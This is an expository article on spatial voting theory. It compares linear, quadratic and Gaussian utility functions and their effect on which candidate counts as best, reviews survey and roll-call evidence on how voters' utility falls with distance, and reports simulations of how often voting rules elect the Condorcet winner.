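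Under quadratic utility, the farthest candidate greatly lowers a voter's average utility, so voters approve more candidates. Voters at 0 now approve B, whose utility of −9 is above their average of −11.3. Under the narrow Gaussian, every voter approves only their favourite, so approval voting is equivalent to plurality.

With Gaussian utility, score voting narrowly elects C, the candidate with the lowest total utility of the three. The 39 voters at 10 have a utility of less than four millionths even for C, their favourite, and less still for the others. Score ballots stretch that tiny difference to the full scale, so each of these voters gives C a 1.

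### The best position under each form

**Quadratic.** Let μ be the mean of the voters' ideal points and c the position of a candidate. For a voter at v, the step from c to v is the step from c to μ plus the step from μ to v, so:

|v − c|² = |v − μ|² + |μ − c|² + 2(v − μ)·(μ − c)

When we add this up over all n voters, the last term disappears, because the voters' displacements from their own mean cancel. That leaves:

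Σ|v − c|² = n|c − μ|² + Σ|v − μ|²

The sum of the voters' squared distances from their mean is the same for every candidate, so total quadratic utility depends only on a candidate's distance from that mean. The utilitarian winner is therefore the candidate nearest the mean voter. The identity behind this result holds in any number of dimensions. Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, notes that people sometimes attribute it to Christiaan Huygens.

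Under linear utility, the best position on a line is the median, which minimizes the total distance to voters. A small step to the right brings a candidate closer to every voter on her right and equally farther from every voter on her left, so the total falls as long as more voters are on her right. In the 100-voter example, moving from 0 towards 3 brings her closer to 59 voters and farther from 41, which reduces the total by 18 per unit moved. Moving from 3 towards 10 increases it by 22 per unit, because 61 voters are then on her left and 39 on her right.

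The candidate nearest the median voter may not have the highest total utility. Suppose 51 voters are at 0 and 49 at 10, with candidates at −2 and 3. The candidate at −2 is nearer the median voter and wins the two-way contest by 51 to 49. The total distance from the voters is 690 for that candidate and 496 for the candidate at 3, who is much closer to the 49 voters at 10. Linear utility and majority rule can therefore favor different candidates even in one dimension, if the candidates are on opposite sides of the median.

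In a plane, the best position under linear utility is the point with the least total distance to the voters. It has no simple formula, and it usually differs from the point given by the median on each axis. With voters at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the medians give (0, 0), where the total distance is 20. The lowest possible total is 19.3, at about (2.1, 2.1).

With Gaussian utility, a candidate's total is Σexp(−|v − c|²/2σ²). A voter at the candidate's position adds 1, a voter one width (σ) away adds 0.61, and a voter three widths away adds 0.011. The total is roughly the number of voters within a width or two of the candidate, so the best position is where voters are most concentrated. For the 100 voters and a width of 1, that is just to the right of 0, where the largest block is.

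When the width σ is large compared with all the distances d, Gaussian utility is close to 1 − d²/2σ², because exp(−x) is close to 1 − x for small x. The approximation is good at a distance of half a width, where it gives 0.875 and the exact utility is 0.882, but it fails at two widths, where it gives −1 and the exact utility is 0.135. The 1 and the factor 1/2σ² are the same for every voter and candidate, so they change neither the winner nor the efficiency score, and the approximation is equivalent to quadratic utility. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, use this relationship to build a model that contains both forms.

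Doubling every distance on the map doubles linear totals and quadruples quadratic totals, so the order of the candidates and the efficiency scores stay the same. It can change Gaussian results, because they also depend on the width of the function. The Gaussian function in pref_voting, a Python library for simulating elections, has a fixed width of 1. With voters at 0, 3 and 10, it makes A the best candidate. Shrinking the whole map to a tenth of its size, with voters at 0, 0.3 and 1, makes C the best.

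### Distant voters and risk

The slope of the utility function is a convenient way to compare the three forms. It is how much a voter gains, per unit of distance, when a candidate moves slightly towards her, and it measures how strongly that voter influences which position is best.

| Distance from voter | Linear | Quadratic | Gaussian, width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.61 |
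| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0.00002 |

Under linear utility, moving a candidate slightly closer to a voter raises that voter's utility by the same amount at any distance. Under quadratic utility the gain grows with distance, so the most distant voters have the most influence on which position is best. Under Gaussian utility the gain is greatest at a distance of one width and then falls toward zero. If the 39 voters at 10 moved to 20, nobody's ranking of A, B and C would change. The best position would move from 4.5 to 8.4 under quadratic utility (the mean), but would stay at 3 under linear utility (the median) and close to 0 under a narrow Gaussian.

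Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with a legislator who wants no new F-22 fighter aircraft. She may have to choose between 1,000 aircraft and 998, or between 60 and 58. Under linear utility, both choices matter equally to her. Under quadratic utility, the first two options differ in utility by 1,000² − 998² = 3,996 and the second two by only 236, so she cares about 17 times as much about two aircraft when both options are far from what she wants. Under Gaussian utility, she hardly cares whether 1,000 or 998 wins.

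Theorists have long disliked quadratic utility's implication that voters are more sensitive to differences between candidates who are far from them. Conevska and Mutlu (2025), in *When Do Voters Stop Caring*, quote Martin Osborne, who wrote in 1995 that he was "uncomfortable" with the implication that extremists are highly sensitive to differences between moderates. They give the example of a Bernie Sanders supporter who can vote in either party's primary. Under quadratic utility, she should vote in the primary between Donald Trump and Jeb Bush instead of the one between Sanders and Hillary Clinton, because the differences between distant candidates matter more to her. They say the quadratic form became standard mainly for mathematical convenience.

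Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal used Gaussian utility in NOMINATE, their method of estimating legislators' positions from votes. They chose it because they believed that people barely notice small departures from their ideal, react sharply at moderate distances, and stop distinguishing between options that are very far away. Surveys and ballot records offer evidence on whether this is true of voters.

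If a voter judges a gamble by its average utility, the formula also determines her attitude to risk. Heitzig and Simmons place two polar options at −1 and 1 and a compromise at 0, and compare the compromise with a coin toss between the poles. A voter at 2, for example, is 3 and 1 away from the poles and 2 away from the compromise. Under linear utility, the compromise and the toss are both worth −2 to her, so she is indifferent. Under quadratic utility, the compromise is worth −4 and the toss −5, so she prefers the compromise. Under Gaussian utility with a width of 1, the compromise is worth 0.14 and the toss 0.31, so she prefers the toss.

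A voter choosing between a compromise candidate and a lottery over the two poles prefers the lottery only if the nearer pole has more than a 50% chance under linear utility, 62.5% under quadratic or 21% under Gaussian. Heitzig and Simmons conclude that models with quadratic utility tend to have more potential consensus options than linear models, and Gaussian models fewer. The choice of utility formula can therefore favour rules that elect compromise candidates.

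### Scoring the 100 voters

The totals for the electorate of 41 voters at 0, 20 at 3 and 39 at 10 are:

| Total utility | A (at 0) | B (at 3) | C (at 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −450 | **−396** | −440 |
| Quadratic | −4,080 | −2,280 | **−2,080** |
| Gaussian, width 1 | **41.2** | 20.5 | 2.7 |

B is at the median, so it is best under linear utility. C is half a unit from the mean of 4.5, and B is 1.5 units from it, so C is best under quadratic utility. A has the same position as the largest block of voters and is best under the narrow Gaussian.

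Social utility efficiency normally averages over many elections, but applying the formula to this one election shows how much a rule's score can depend on the form of the utility function.

| Elected | Rules that elect this candidate | Linear | Quadratic | Gaussian, width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plurality | −65% | −173% | 100% |
| B | Borda, Coombs, Condorcet methods | 100% | 73% | −5% |
| C | IRV, two-round runoff | −35% | 100% | −95% |

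IRV scores 100% under one formula and does worse than a random choice under the other two. Under linear utility, for instance, the three candidates average −428.7. IRV's winner, C, is 11.3 below that average and the best candidate, B, is 32.7 above it, so IRV scores −11.3 ÷ 32.7, or −35%. Scores can fall below −100%, as Plurality's −173% does under quadratic utility, because the worst candidate can be farther below the average than the best is above it.

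Gaussian utility alone can make A, B or C the best candidate, depending on its width. A is best for widths below about 3.75, B for widths from there to about 6.7, and C for greater widths. A researcher who reports results for "Gaussian utility" without the width and the spread of the voters therefore omits information that can change the outcome.

### Why symmetric electorates remove much of the conflict

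The 100 voters are lopsided, with a mean well to the right of the median. In a centrally symmetric electorate, every voter has a counterpart at the same distance from the centre in the opposite direction. The candidate nearest the centre is then both the quadratic winner and the Condorcet winner, in any number of dimensions.

The quadratic half is immediate, because the voters' mean is the centre. For the majority half, measure positions from the centre and let candidate a be nearer to it than candidate b. A voter at v prefers a when |v − a|² is less than |v − b|², which simplifies to:

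2v·(b − a) < |b|² − |a|²

The right-hand side is positive, because b is farther from the centre. The left-hand sides for two opposite voters, v and −v, are the same number with opposite signs, so at least one of them is zero or negative, and that voter prefers a. Each pair therefore either splits its votes or gives both to a, and a wins if at least one pair gives it both votes or if a voter stands at the centre. The same holds for every two candidates, so the majority prefers whichever is closer to the centre, and its preferences cannot form a cycle.

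This result is about a fixed list of candidates. A harder question is whether some position can beat or tie every other point in the space. Charles Plott's theorem, one of the foundational results Miller presents, shows that this depends on a similar balance of opposing voters, which an electorate with two or more dimensions almost never has exactly. Richard McKelvey's cycling theorem adds that without such a position, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. With a few candidates, approximate symmetry is usually enough, because a small imbalance matters only when two candidates are almost equally far from the centre.

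Symmetry alone does not guarantee that linear and Gaussian utility count the same candidate as best. They do if the distribution of voters also looks the same in every direction from its centre and thins out steadily with distance, as the standard normal distribution does.

Again suppose a is nearer the centre than b. The centre then lies on a's side of the line of points equally far from a and b. Reflection across this line pairs each point on b's side with a point on a's side that is nearer the centre and so has more voters. A voter at the point on a's side gains exactly as much from electing a instead of b as a voter at its mirror point loses. Gainers outnumber losers in every pair, so a has the higher total utility. The argument assumes only that utility falls with distance, so it covers linear, quadratic and Gaussian utility.

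Two studies that use different utility functions can agree on the best candidate in every election and still report different efficiencies for the same rule. Suppose voters on a line follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, three candidates stand at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the centre, and a rule elects the middle one. Linear, quadratic and Gaussian utility all rank the candidates in the same order, but the rule's efficiency is 18% under quadratic utility, 5% under linear utility and −14% under a Gaussian of width 1.

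### Where the forms part

When the distribution of voters is skewed, the best position can differ under all three utility functions. If voters' positions on a line follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, most voters are near 0 and a long tail stretches to the right. The best position for a candidate is then 1 under quadratic utility, 0.69 under linear utility and close to 0 under a narrow Gaussian.

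When voters form separate camps, the best candidate under Gaussian utility can differ from the best under linear and quadratic utility, even if the electorate is symmetric. For example, with 49 voters at −5, 2 at 0 and 49 at 5, a candidate at 0 beats a candidate at 5 by 51 votes to 49 and has the higher total under both linear and quadratic utility. Under a Gaussian of width 1, the candidate at 0 has a total of about 2 and the candidate at 5 has about 49.

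The centre is the best position only if the Gaussian is wide enough, and the width needed depends on the camps. If two equal camps are normally distributed around −1 and 1 with standard deviation s, the centre is best when σ² + s² is at least 1, where σ is the Gaussian's width. In the polarised electorates that McCune and Wilson simulated, s ranged from 0.25 to 0.70, so σ would need to be at least 0.97 for the most divided electorates and 0.71 for the least divided. With a narrower Gaussian, the best position is inside or near a camp, and a rule that elects centrists scores lower as a result.

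Linear and quadratic utility can favour different candidates when the distribution of voters is elongated. Suppose 50 voters are at (−10, 0), 50 at (10, 0) and one at (0, 0), with one candidate at (5, 0) and the other at (0, 4). The candidate at (0, 4) is nearer the centre, wins the majority contest by 51 to 50 and has the higher total quadratic utility. But the candidate at (5, 0) has the higher total linear utility, because her total distance from the voters is 1,005, compared with 1,081 for her opponent. Moving from the centre towards one camp takes a candidate equally far from the other, so the changes in distance cancel, while moving sideways takes her farther from both.

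The Gaussian form shows the same pattern in an electorate with no camps at all. If voters follow a normal distribution centred on the origin with standard deviations of 3 and 1 on the two axes, the average utility of a candidate at (x, y) is proportional to:

exp(−x²/2(9 + σ²) − y²/2(1 + σ²))

With σ = 1, a candidate at (2, 0) scores 0.82 on this expression and one at (0, 1) scores 0.78. The first candidate is therefore the Gaussian winner, although it is twice as far from the centre and a majority prefers the second. Merrill's simulations stretched the electorate in this way by varying the correlation between dimensions.

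### Pivato's conditions for Condorcet and utilitarian winners to agree

Pivato generalizes these cases into a test. For each pair of candidates a and b, a voter's utility difference is her utility for a minus her utility for b. Total utility is higher for a when the mean of these differences is positive, and a majority prefers a when their median is positive. Pivato calls an electorate "reasonable" if the mean and the median have the same sign for every pair. In a reasonable electorate, majorities rank the candidates in the same order as total utility, so their preferences cannot form a cycle and the utilitarian winner is also the Condorcet winner.

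The 100 voters fail this test under quadratic utility. For B against C, the utility difference is +16 for 41 voters, +4 for 20 and −24 for 39. The median is +4, so a majority prefers B, but the mean is −2, so C has the higher total. Under the narrow Gaussian, the test fails for A against B. The mean difference is about 0.21 in A's favour, while the median is about −2 × 10⁻¹¹. The median voter is one of those at 10, whose preference for B decides the majority contest but is too small to noticeably affect the total.

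It is sufficient for the mean difference to exceed the standard deviation of the differences, because a median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. Few elections have gaps that large. Pivato's more useful results are about large, randomly generated electorates. If voters' utilities are drawn independently from one distribution, and the mean and median of the utility difference between each pair of candidates are nonzero and share a sign in that distribution, the probability that the electorate is reasonable tends to 1 as it grows.

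He also bounds the speed of convergence. Apart from a term that soon becomes negligible, the chance of failure with m candidates and n voters is at most m²C/(2n). To find C, divide the variance of the difference in utility between two candidates by the square of its mean, and take the largest result over all pairs. With seven candidates, C = 10 and 10,000 voters, the chance is below 2.5%. C = 10 means that every pair of candidates is at least 0.32 standard deviations apart in average utility. If the closest pair is only 0.01 standard deviations apart, C is 10,000, and the same guarantee requires 10 million voters.

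The theorem does not cover the random society of impartial culture. All candidates have the same distribution of utilities, so every mean difference in the underlying population is zero and C is infinite. This is why majority voting between two candidates achieves only 81.6% of the available utility in that model, however many people vote. Pivato treats exact ties as a minor technical problem, because candidates with equal averages end up with almost equal total utility per voter, so choosing the wrong one loses little utility.

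For spatial models he proves agreement in large electorates, provided no two candidates are equally far from the centre, in these cases:

- Voters follow any normal distribution, round or elongated, and utility is quadratic.
- Voters follow a distribution that is round in two or more dimensions, and the loss from distance accelerates, as when it is d raised to a power greater than 1.
- The distribution is "balanced" for the chosen loss function, which must be increasing and must never flatten out as distance grows.

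Balance has two main requirements. Total loss must depend only on a candidate's distance from one best point, and every line that splits the voters in half (in three dimensions, every such plane) must pass through that point. The second requirement means that a majority prefers the nearer candidate, and by the law of large numbers that candidate also has the higher total utility.

Linear utility qualifies as a loss function, but the elongated electorates above are not balanced for it, because moving a candidate sideways lowers average utility more than moving it equally far along the main axis. A Gaussian loss flattens out beyond one width, so the theorem does not apply to it. The folding argument covers some of the cases the theorem misses, namely round electorates that thin out from the centre.

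If a researcher draws thousands of voters from a single round normal distribution, the Condorcet winner will almost always be the utilitarian winner under linear, quadratic and Gaussian utility. Condorcet methods will therefore score close to 100% on total utility, but this mostly reflects the choice of electorate. A simulation needs skewed, polarised or elongated electorates to make the Condorcet and utilitarian standards conflict.

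Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, objects to Pivato's description of reasonability as a "mild assumption". Suppose everyone has a utility of 0.9 under the present policy, and a proposal would give 60% of people a utility of 1 and the rest 0. The proposal wins 60% of the vote but would lower average utility from 0.9 to 0.6. Someone who knew just the vote and the present average could conclude only that the proposal's average lies between 0.54 and 0.96. Manski shows that such a range always contains the status quo's value, so nobody can tell from the vote alone which policy is better.

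The two papers are consistent because Manski does not restrict utilities, whereas Pivato proves what follows from particular restrictions. Pivato calls it an empirical question whether a given society meets his condition, and suggests surveying a sample of voters about their utilities before relying on a Condorcet method.

All these totals also assume that a unit of distance matters equally to everyone. Pivato's *Statistical utilitarianism* (2013) relaxes this assumption by multiplying each voter's utilities by a random intensity. If intensities are independent of everything else and average 1, their differences nearly average out in a large electorate. In his example, where the observed utilities also contain random errors, 600,000 voters are enough to give a 99% probability of picking an option within 0.2 points of the best possible average on an 18-point scale.

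The most important assumption is that how strongly voters care is independent of which camp they belong to. Intensity that varies at random within each camp matters little, but a difference in intensity between camps can change which candidate counts as best. If the 39 voters at 10 cared 1.6 times as much about each unit of distance as the other 61 did, C would replace B as the best candidate under linear utility.

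## How fast voters' utility falls with distance, from surveys and roll-call votes

A voter who always picks the nearer candidate casts the same ballots under linear, quadratic and Gaussian utility, so those ballots can't show which form is right. Real voters sometimes pick the farther candidate, skip contests, and avoid candidates whose positions are unclear to them. Political scientists use these departures to estimate how utility falls with distance.

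### Legislators' votes

A roll call is a recorded yea-or-nay vote in a legislature. Roll-call models place each legislator at an ideal point, usually on a line, and give each roll call two points, one for the outcome if the motion passes and one for the outcome if it fails. Nobody observes these positions, so the researcher estimates them all together by choosing the ones that best fit the recorded votes.

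These models assume that a legislator's utility for an outcome is a function of its distance plus a random term, which stands for everything else that might move her, such as a favour owed to a colleague. If the difference between the two random terms follows a standard normal distribution, then:

Probability of voting yea = Φ(distance utility of yea − distance utility of nay)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. How often she votes for the farther outcome depends on the utility form. In the table, the two outcomes are always half a unit apart and on the same side of her. The forms are scaled to give the same probability when the outcomes are 1 and 1.5 units away.

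| Distances of the two outcomes | Linear | Quadratic | Gaussian, width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | 92% | 61% | 72% |
| 1 and 1.5 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 and 2.5 | 92% | 99.4% | 68% |
| 3 and 3.5 | 92% | 99.99% | 52% |

The percentages are a legislator's chances of voting for the nearer outcome. When both outcomes are far from her, she almost always votes for the nearer one if her utility is quadratic, but nearly at random if it is Gaussian.

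Carroll and colleagues used this difference to test the two forms against each other. Let x = d²/2σ², so that Gaussian utility is the endless sum 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + …, whose first two terms are equivalent to quadratic utility. They multiplied all the later terms by a number α between 0 and 1:

Distance utility = k × [1 − x + α(x²/2 − x³/6 + …)]

The constant k sets how much distance matters relative to the random terms. The formula is quadratic when α = 0 and Gaussian when α = 1. They estimated both α and the positions from the votes.

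They first tested the method on simulated votes by 100 legislators on 500 questions. It estimated α at 0.985 when the simulated legislators had Gaussian utility and at 0.054 when they had quadratic utility. For the US Senate of 2005–07, the estimate was 0.996, with a standard deviation of 0.004, even though the computation started at α = 0 with positions taken from the quadratic model.

They then repeated the estimate for every Congress. The House strongly supports the Gaussian form in every Congress after 1829, but the smaller Senate does so consistently only from the late 1940s. Earlier Senate estimates are often imprecise, and the one for 1797–99, 0.215, leans towards quadratic utility. That Senate had 43 members and 194 votes, and estimates become more precise with more legislators and votes. The US Supreme Court from 1953 to 2008, the European Parliament, the French Fourth Republic and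 the California legislature all gave values of 0.986 or more.

This is strong evidence against quadratic utility for legislators, but the test compared it with only one alternative. No value of α in the formula gives linear utility. A simulation also needs the width of the Gaussian relative to the spread of a real electorate, which α doesn't provide.

The legislators' estimated positions also depended little on the form of the utility function. For the 2005–07 Senate, positions from the mixed formula correlated at 0.950 with those from the quadratic model and at 0.958 with those from the Gaussian model.

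### Election surveys

Surveys ask voters to place themselves and the candidates on the same scale, so researchers can measure distance without looking at the vote. Some of the evidence concerns candidates whose positions are unclear. A voter with quadratic utility should prefer a candidate with a known position to an unclear one with the same average position, because the uncertainty raises her expected loss by the variance of the position, whatever the distance. A voter with linear utility should be indifferent between them if all the unclear candidate's possible positions lie on the same side of her.

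Bartels (1986), in *Issue Voting Under Uncertainty*, found that voters in the 1980 US presidential election disliked uncertainty, and that it rivalled distance on the issues in its influence on their choices. This fits quadratic utility but could also arise without it, since a voter may be indifferent to a gamble with known odds and still mistrust a candidate whose odds she can't judge. Berinsky and Lewis (2007), in *An Estimate of Risk Aversion in the U.S. Electorate*, used American data from 1972 to 1996 to estimate voters' attitude to risk instead of assuming a utility form. They found no sign of the strong risk aversion that quadratic utility implies.

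Studies across many countries support linear utility. In *Linear and quadratic utility loss functions in voting behavior research*, Singh (2014) compared how well linear and quadratic utility predicted whether people in 20 countries voted and for whom, and linear utility predicted better.

Tiemann (2019), in *The shape of utility functions and voter attitudes towards risk*, let the data choose the exponent. He used 90 post-election surveys from 44 polities between 1996 and 2011, most with one to two thousand respondents, who had placed themselves and the parties on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. For each election he fitted this formula, along with terms for party loyalty, age, education and other influences:

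Distance utility = −a × d^β

An exponent β of 1 means that utility falls linearly with distance, and 2 means that it falls quadratically. The estimates for the 90 elections clustered around 1, and none came close to 2. The exponent was slightly above 1 in Japan, South Africa and Ukraine. It was below 1 in Bulgaria, Portugal and Taiwan, so each further step away reduced a voter's utility by less than the one before.

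Tiemann then replaced each party's fixed position with a spread of possible positions, wider for respondents who had misplaced the party by more, and the exponents hardly changed. He cautions that the estimates of a and β depend on each other, because a larger exponent with a smaller multiplier can fit the same votes about equally well.

In Tiemann's formula, utility falls faster and faster with distance if β is above 1, and more and more slowly if β is below 1, whereas a Gaussian falls faster at first and then more slowly. If voters' utility were Gaussian, with a width of a few points on the 11-point scale, the best-fitting β could well be close to 1, because a straight line roughly fits the middle of the S-shaped curve. The linear result for voters and the Gaussian result for legislators may therefore conflict less than they seem to, and both reject the quadratic form.

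Using one exponent per country also hides differences between voters. Jenke (2018) found in a Duke University dissertation that voters who see politics as a matter of moral conviction have a nonlinear utility function.

### Voters who skip a contest

Conevska and Mutlu tested linear utility against an S-shaped curve like the Gaussian, using ballots instead of surveys. Their data are anonymous records of whole ballots from the 2020 US general election, including about 6 million complete ones from California and 2.6 million from Colorado. They placed each voter by counting how often she took the Republican side on ballot measures, using ten measures in California and nine in Colorado. They treated leaving a contest blank on a submitted ballot as a sign of indifference.

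California's primary sends the top two candidates to the general election regardless of party, and in 2020 it produced 21 contests between two Democrats for Congress and the state legislature. Conservative voters are far from both Democrats. They should care more than liberals about the difference between the two if utility is quadratic, and equally if it is linear. Instead, the more conservative voters were, the more often they left the contest blank. The pattern reversed in the two contests between Republicans. The link between ideology and blank votes also appeared among people who had not voted a straight party line elsewhere on the ballot, so party loyalty alone doesn't account for it.

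A utility curve that flattens from the start would also produce this result. To distinguish that curve from an S-shaped one, Conevska and Mutlu looked at moderates in contests between a Democrat and a Republican. If a voter is slightly off the midpoint between two candidates and both move outwards by equal steps, her distance to each grows but the difference between those distances stays the same. Under an S-shaped curve, the difference in her utility from the two candidates should rise and then fall.

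Abstention among moderates followed this pattern. In California, a 0.1 rise in a contest's polarisation was associated with about 8 percentage points fewer blank votes among moderates when polarisation was below average, and about 3 points more when it was above average. In Colorado, the figures were 3 points fewer and 2 points more.

The measure of polarisation is the weakest part of the study. Conevska and Mutlu had no positions for individual candidates, so they multiplied the Democrat's share among the most liberal voters by the Republican's share among the most conservative. A little-known challenger would lower that product just as a moderate one would. They also consider whether conservatives hear less about the candidates when both are Democrats. They answer that people don't bother to learn about a contest when they have little at stake in it. That is plausible, but it means we can't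 tell from a blank vote whether the voter didn't care about the contest or didn't know enough about it.

### Whether distance is the right measure

All these estimates assume that distance is what matters to voters. With several issues, a researcher must also decide how to combine the gaps on each. Straight-line and city-block distance are two cases of one formula, named after Hermann Minkowski:

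Distance = (|gap on issue 1|ᵖ + |gap on issue 2|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

Minkowski distance with exponent p is city-block distance when p = 1 and straight-line distance when p = 2. A voter at (0, 0) prefers a candidate at (3, 0) to one at (2, 2) when p is below about 1.71, and her preference reverses when p is above it.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distance between voters and candidates. Enelow, Mendell and Ramesh (1988), in *A Comparison of Two Distance Metrics Through Regression Diagnostics*, used a survey from the 1984 US election and found that the choice of metric changed which issues appeared to influence voters, and that simple statistics could not show which metric was better. Grynaviski and Corrigan (2006), in *Specification Issues in Proximity Models of Candidate Evaluation*, still found little consensus. *Evaluating Voter-Candidate Proximity In A Non-Euclidean Space*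 calls both metrics less than ideal and proposes estimating a general Minkowski distance instead.

George Rabinowitz and Stuart Elaine Macdonald made a more basic objection in 1989. In their directional theory each issue has a neutral point, and voters want a candidate who is on their side of it and feels strongly. If positions run from −5 to 5 with 0 as neutral, utility is the voter's position times the candidate's, summed over the issues. A voter at 1 is nearer to a candidate at −1 than to one at 4, but the products are −1 and 4, so she votes for the candidate at 4.

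Samuel Merrill and Bernard Grofman combined the two ideas. For a voter at v and a candidate at c, with a mixing weight t between 0 and 1:

Utility = −t|v − c|² + (1 − t) × 2v·c

Multiplying out the square gives 2v·c − t|c|², plus a term that is the same for every candidate. The voter therefore ranks the candidates by how close t × c is to her, where t × c is the candidate's position pulled towards the neutral point. Merrill and Grofman call these positions shadows. With t = 1/2, the candidates at −1 and 4 have shadows at −0.5 and 2, so the voter at 1 prefers the second.

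This result is convenient for simulations because voters of the mixed kind fill in their ballots exactly as voters would in an ordinary spatial model with lower candidate dispersion. The utilitarian winner is likewise the candidate whose shadow is nearest the mean voter. The equivalence fails only at t = 0, where, on a line, every voter to the right of neutral ranks the candidates from right to left and every voter to the left of neutral ranks them from left to right.

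There is evidence for both distance-based and directional voting. Adams, Bishin and Dow, in *Representation in Congressional Campaigns*, report support for directional voting in US Senate elections, and suggest that voters discount promises because a single senator can deliver only part of them. Bølstad and Dinas argue that voters sort parties into two sides and reward those on their own, using distance mainly to choose among the parties on that side. Artiga González and Granic, in *Spatial Voting Meets Spatial Policy Positions*, gave participants in an online experiment written policy statements instead of numbers, and most choices followed distance. Lewis and King (1999) concluded that the published tests depended on unchecked statistical assumptions, and that different assumptions reversed the answer.

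*Euclidean Revealed Preferences* (Henry and Mourifié, 2011) tests whether voters choose the nearest candidate by straight-line distance, without assuming a particular formula for how utility falls with distance. The test uses each person's votes in several contests at once. Suppose positions lie on a line, with the midpoint between the two presidential candidates at 0 and the midpoint between the two congressional candidates at 2. Under the model, someone who votes for the left-hand presidential candidate must be below 0, and someone who votes for the right-hand congressional candidate must be above 2. No position is consistent with both votes, so a ballot that combines them contradicts the model. Henry and Mourifié strongly rejected the model in all three US national elections they examined.

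A rejection of this kind shows that some voters break the rule, but the rule may still describe voters well. The journal version, *Euclidean revealed preferences* (2013), lets voters also judge candidates on a quality other than position, and calculates how much voters would have to differ for the data to fit.

### What choices cannot reveal

The table of percentages shows how much the estimates depend on the random term. A legislator who picks the nearer outcome 92% of the time when the outcomes are 1 and 1.5 units away, and 52% of the time when they are 3 and 3.5 units away, appears to have Gaussian utility. But linear utility would produce the same percentages if the random influences on her vote were about 32 times as large for the farther pair. Researchers rule this out by assuming that the random terms have the same spread at every distance.

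Dropping the random terms doesn't help, because nobody observes where the outcomes lie. Whatever ideal points one then assigns to the legislators, some choice of outcomes and utility functions will reproduce every recorded vote.

Carroll and colleagues write that their legislators behave "as if" they had such utility functions, and that vote buying, or a second dimension squeezed into one, could lead to a different shape. They tested one version of the second possibility by generating votes from quadratic utility in two dimensions and fitting them in one. The estimate of α was 0.038, so a missing dimension doesn't by itself make quadratic voters look Gaussian. They think the votes do establish the chance that a legislator at a given position chooses one outcome over another. That is enough to simulate how people vote, but adding up their utilities requires the curve itself.

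Adding up voters' utilities also requires that a unit of utility be the same for every voter, and we can't learn from votes whether it is. Multiplying all of a voter's distance utilities and random terms by ten changes none of her choices. Roll-call models assume that everyone's random terms are the same size, which hides the problem.

That convention matters in a second model that Carroll and colleagues fitted, which gives each legislator a Gaussian of her own width. Extreme legislators generally had narrower curves than moderates, meaning that they strayed less often from the nearer outcome. To illustrate this, they imagine the Supreme Court justices Anthony Kennedy and Antonin Scalia each choosing between two opinions, with both justices equally far from the opinion they prefer. If their curves are equally wide, they are equally likely to join the wrong opinion. If Scalia's curve is narrower,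 he is less likely to. This could be because he cares more, but he would vote in nearly the same way if he cared exactly as much as Kennedy and were less open to outside influences. With quadratic utility the two explanations are mathematically the same.

Suppose the 39 voters at 10 care enough more than the others that C, rather than B, is the best candidate under linear utility. If their random terms are larger in the same proportion, they vote exactly as they would if they cared no more than the others, so no number of ballots could show whether B or C has the higher total utility.

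## Simulations scored by how often the Condorcet winner is elected

Condorcet efficiency does not require comparing voters' utilities, because rankings alone determine which candidate beats every rival. Chamberlin and Cohen (1978), in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, used it to compare plurality, the Borda count, IRV and Coombs's rule under impartial culture and then in a spatial model.

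### Chamberlin and Cohen's comparison

Each election had four candidates and either 21 or 1,000 voters. In the spatial model, every voter had a position on four issues. According to Hayes (1987), in *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting*, the program drew each voter's position on the first issue from a standard normal distribution, added new random noise to each position to get the next, and then rescaled every issue to a variance of 1. The issues are therefore correlated, and about two-thirds of the variation among voters lies along a single axis.

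Candidates came from the same process at three levels of dispersion. The medium setting had a variance of 1 and the high setting 1.5. For the low setting, Hayes gives a variance of 0.04, but Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* gives a dispersion of 0.4.

The table shows Condorcet efficiencies in percent, for 21 voters before the slash and 1,000 after it. The figures come from Accurate Democracy, and Hayes gives the same values for plurality and Borda.

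| Rule | Impartial culture | Low dispersion | Medium dispersion | High dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 69 / 69 | 59 / 27 | 53 / 33 | 77 / 70 |
| IRV | 92 / 92 | 72 / 32 | 75 / 60 | 90 / 84 |
| Borda count | 86 / 89 | 83 / 85 | 83 / 86 | 92 / 97 |
| Coombs | 93 / 91 | 96 / 81 | 98 / 99 | 99 / 99 |

IRV's 32% with 1,000 voters and tightly grouped candidates is not far above the 25% that a random choice among four candidates would achieve.

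The number of voters makes little difference under impartial culture but a large difference in the spatial model. At low dispersion, IRV's score falls from 72% with 21 voters to 32% with 1,000. A likely reason is that a sample of 21 is often lopsided, so the Condorcet winner may be an off-centre candidate with many first-place votes. In a large electorate, the Condorcet winner is usually the most central candidate, whom IRV tends to eliminate. A simulation with a few dozen voters can therefore overstate how often IRV elects the Condorcet winner in a large electorate.

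Chamberlin and Cohen also recorded where the winners stood. With 1,000 voters and low dispersion, each rule elected the nearest, second, third and farthest candidate from the centre this often:

| Rule | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | 87% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Borda count | 81% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Coombs | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| IRV | 33% | 33% | 29% | 5% |
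| Plurality | 23% | 27% | 12% | 38% |

Plurality elected the farthest candidate more often than any other candidate. IRV rarely did, because its last count is a two-way contest, which the farthest candidate usually loses. IRV elected the other three candidates almost equally often.

### How the central candidate loses

Suppose voters on a line follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. One candidate is at the centre, and two rivals are at equal distances on either side. The central candidate is the first choice of voters less than halfway to either rival, and each rival is the first choice of the remaining voters on her side.

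| Distance of each rival from the centre | First places, centre | First places, each rival | Centre's vote against either rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 45% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 38% | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 68% | 16% | 84% |

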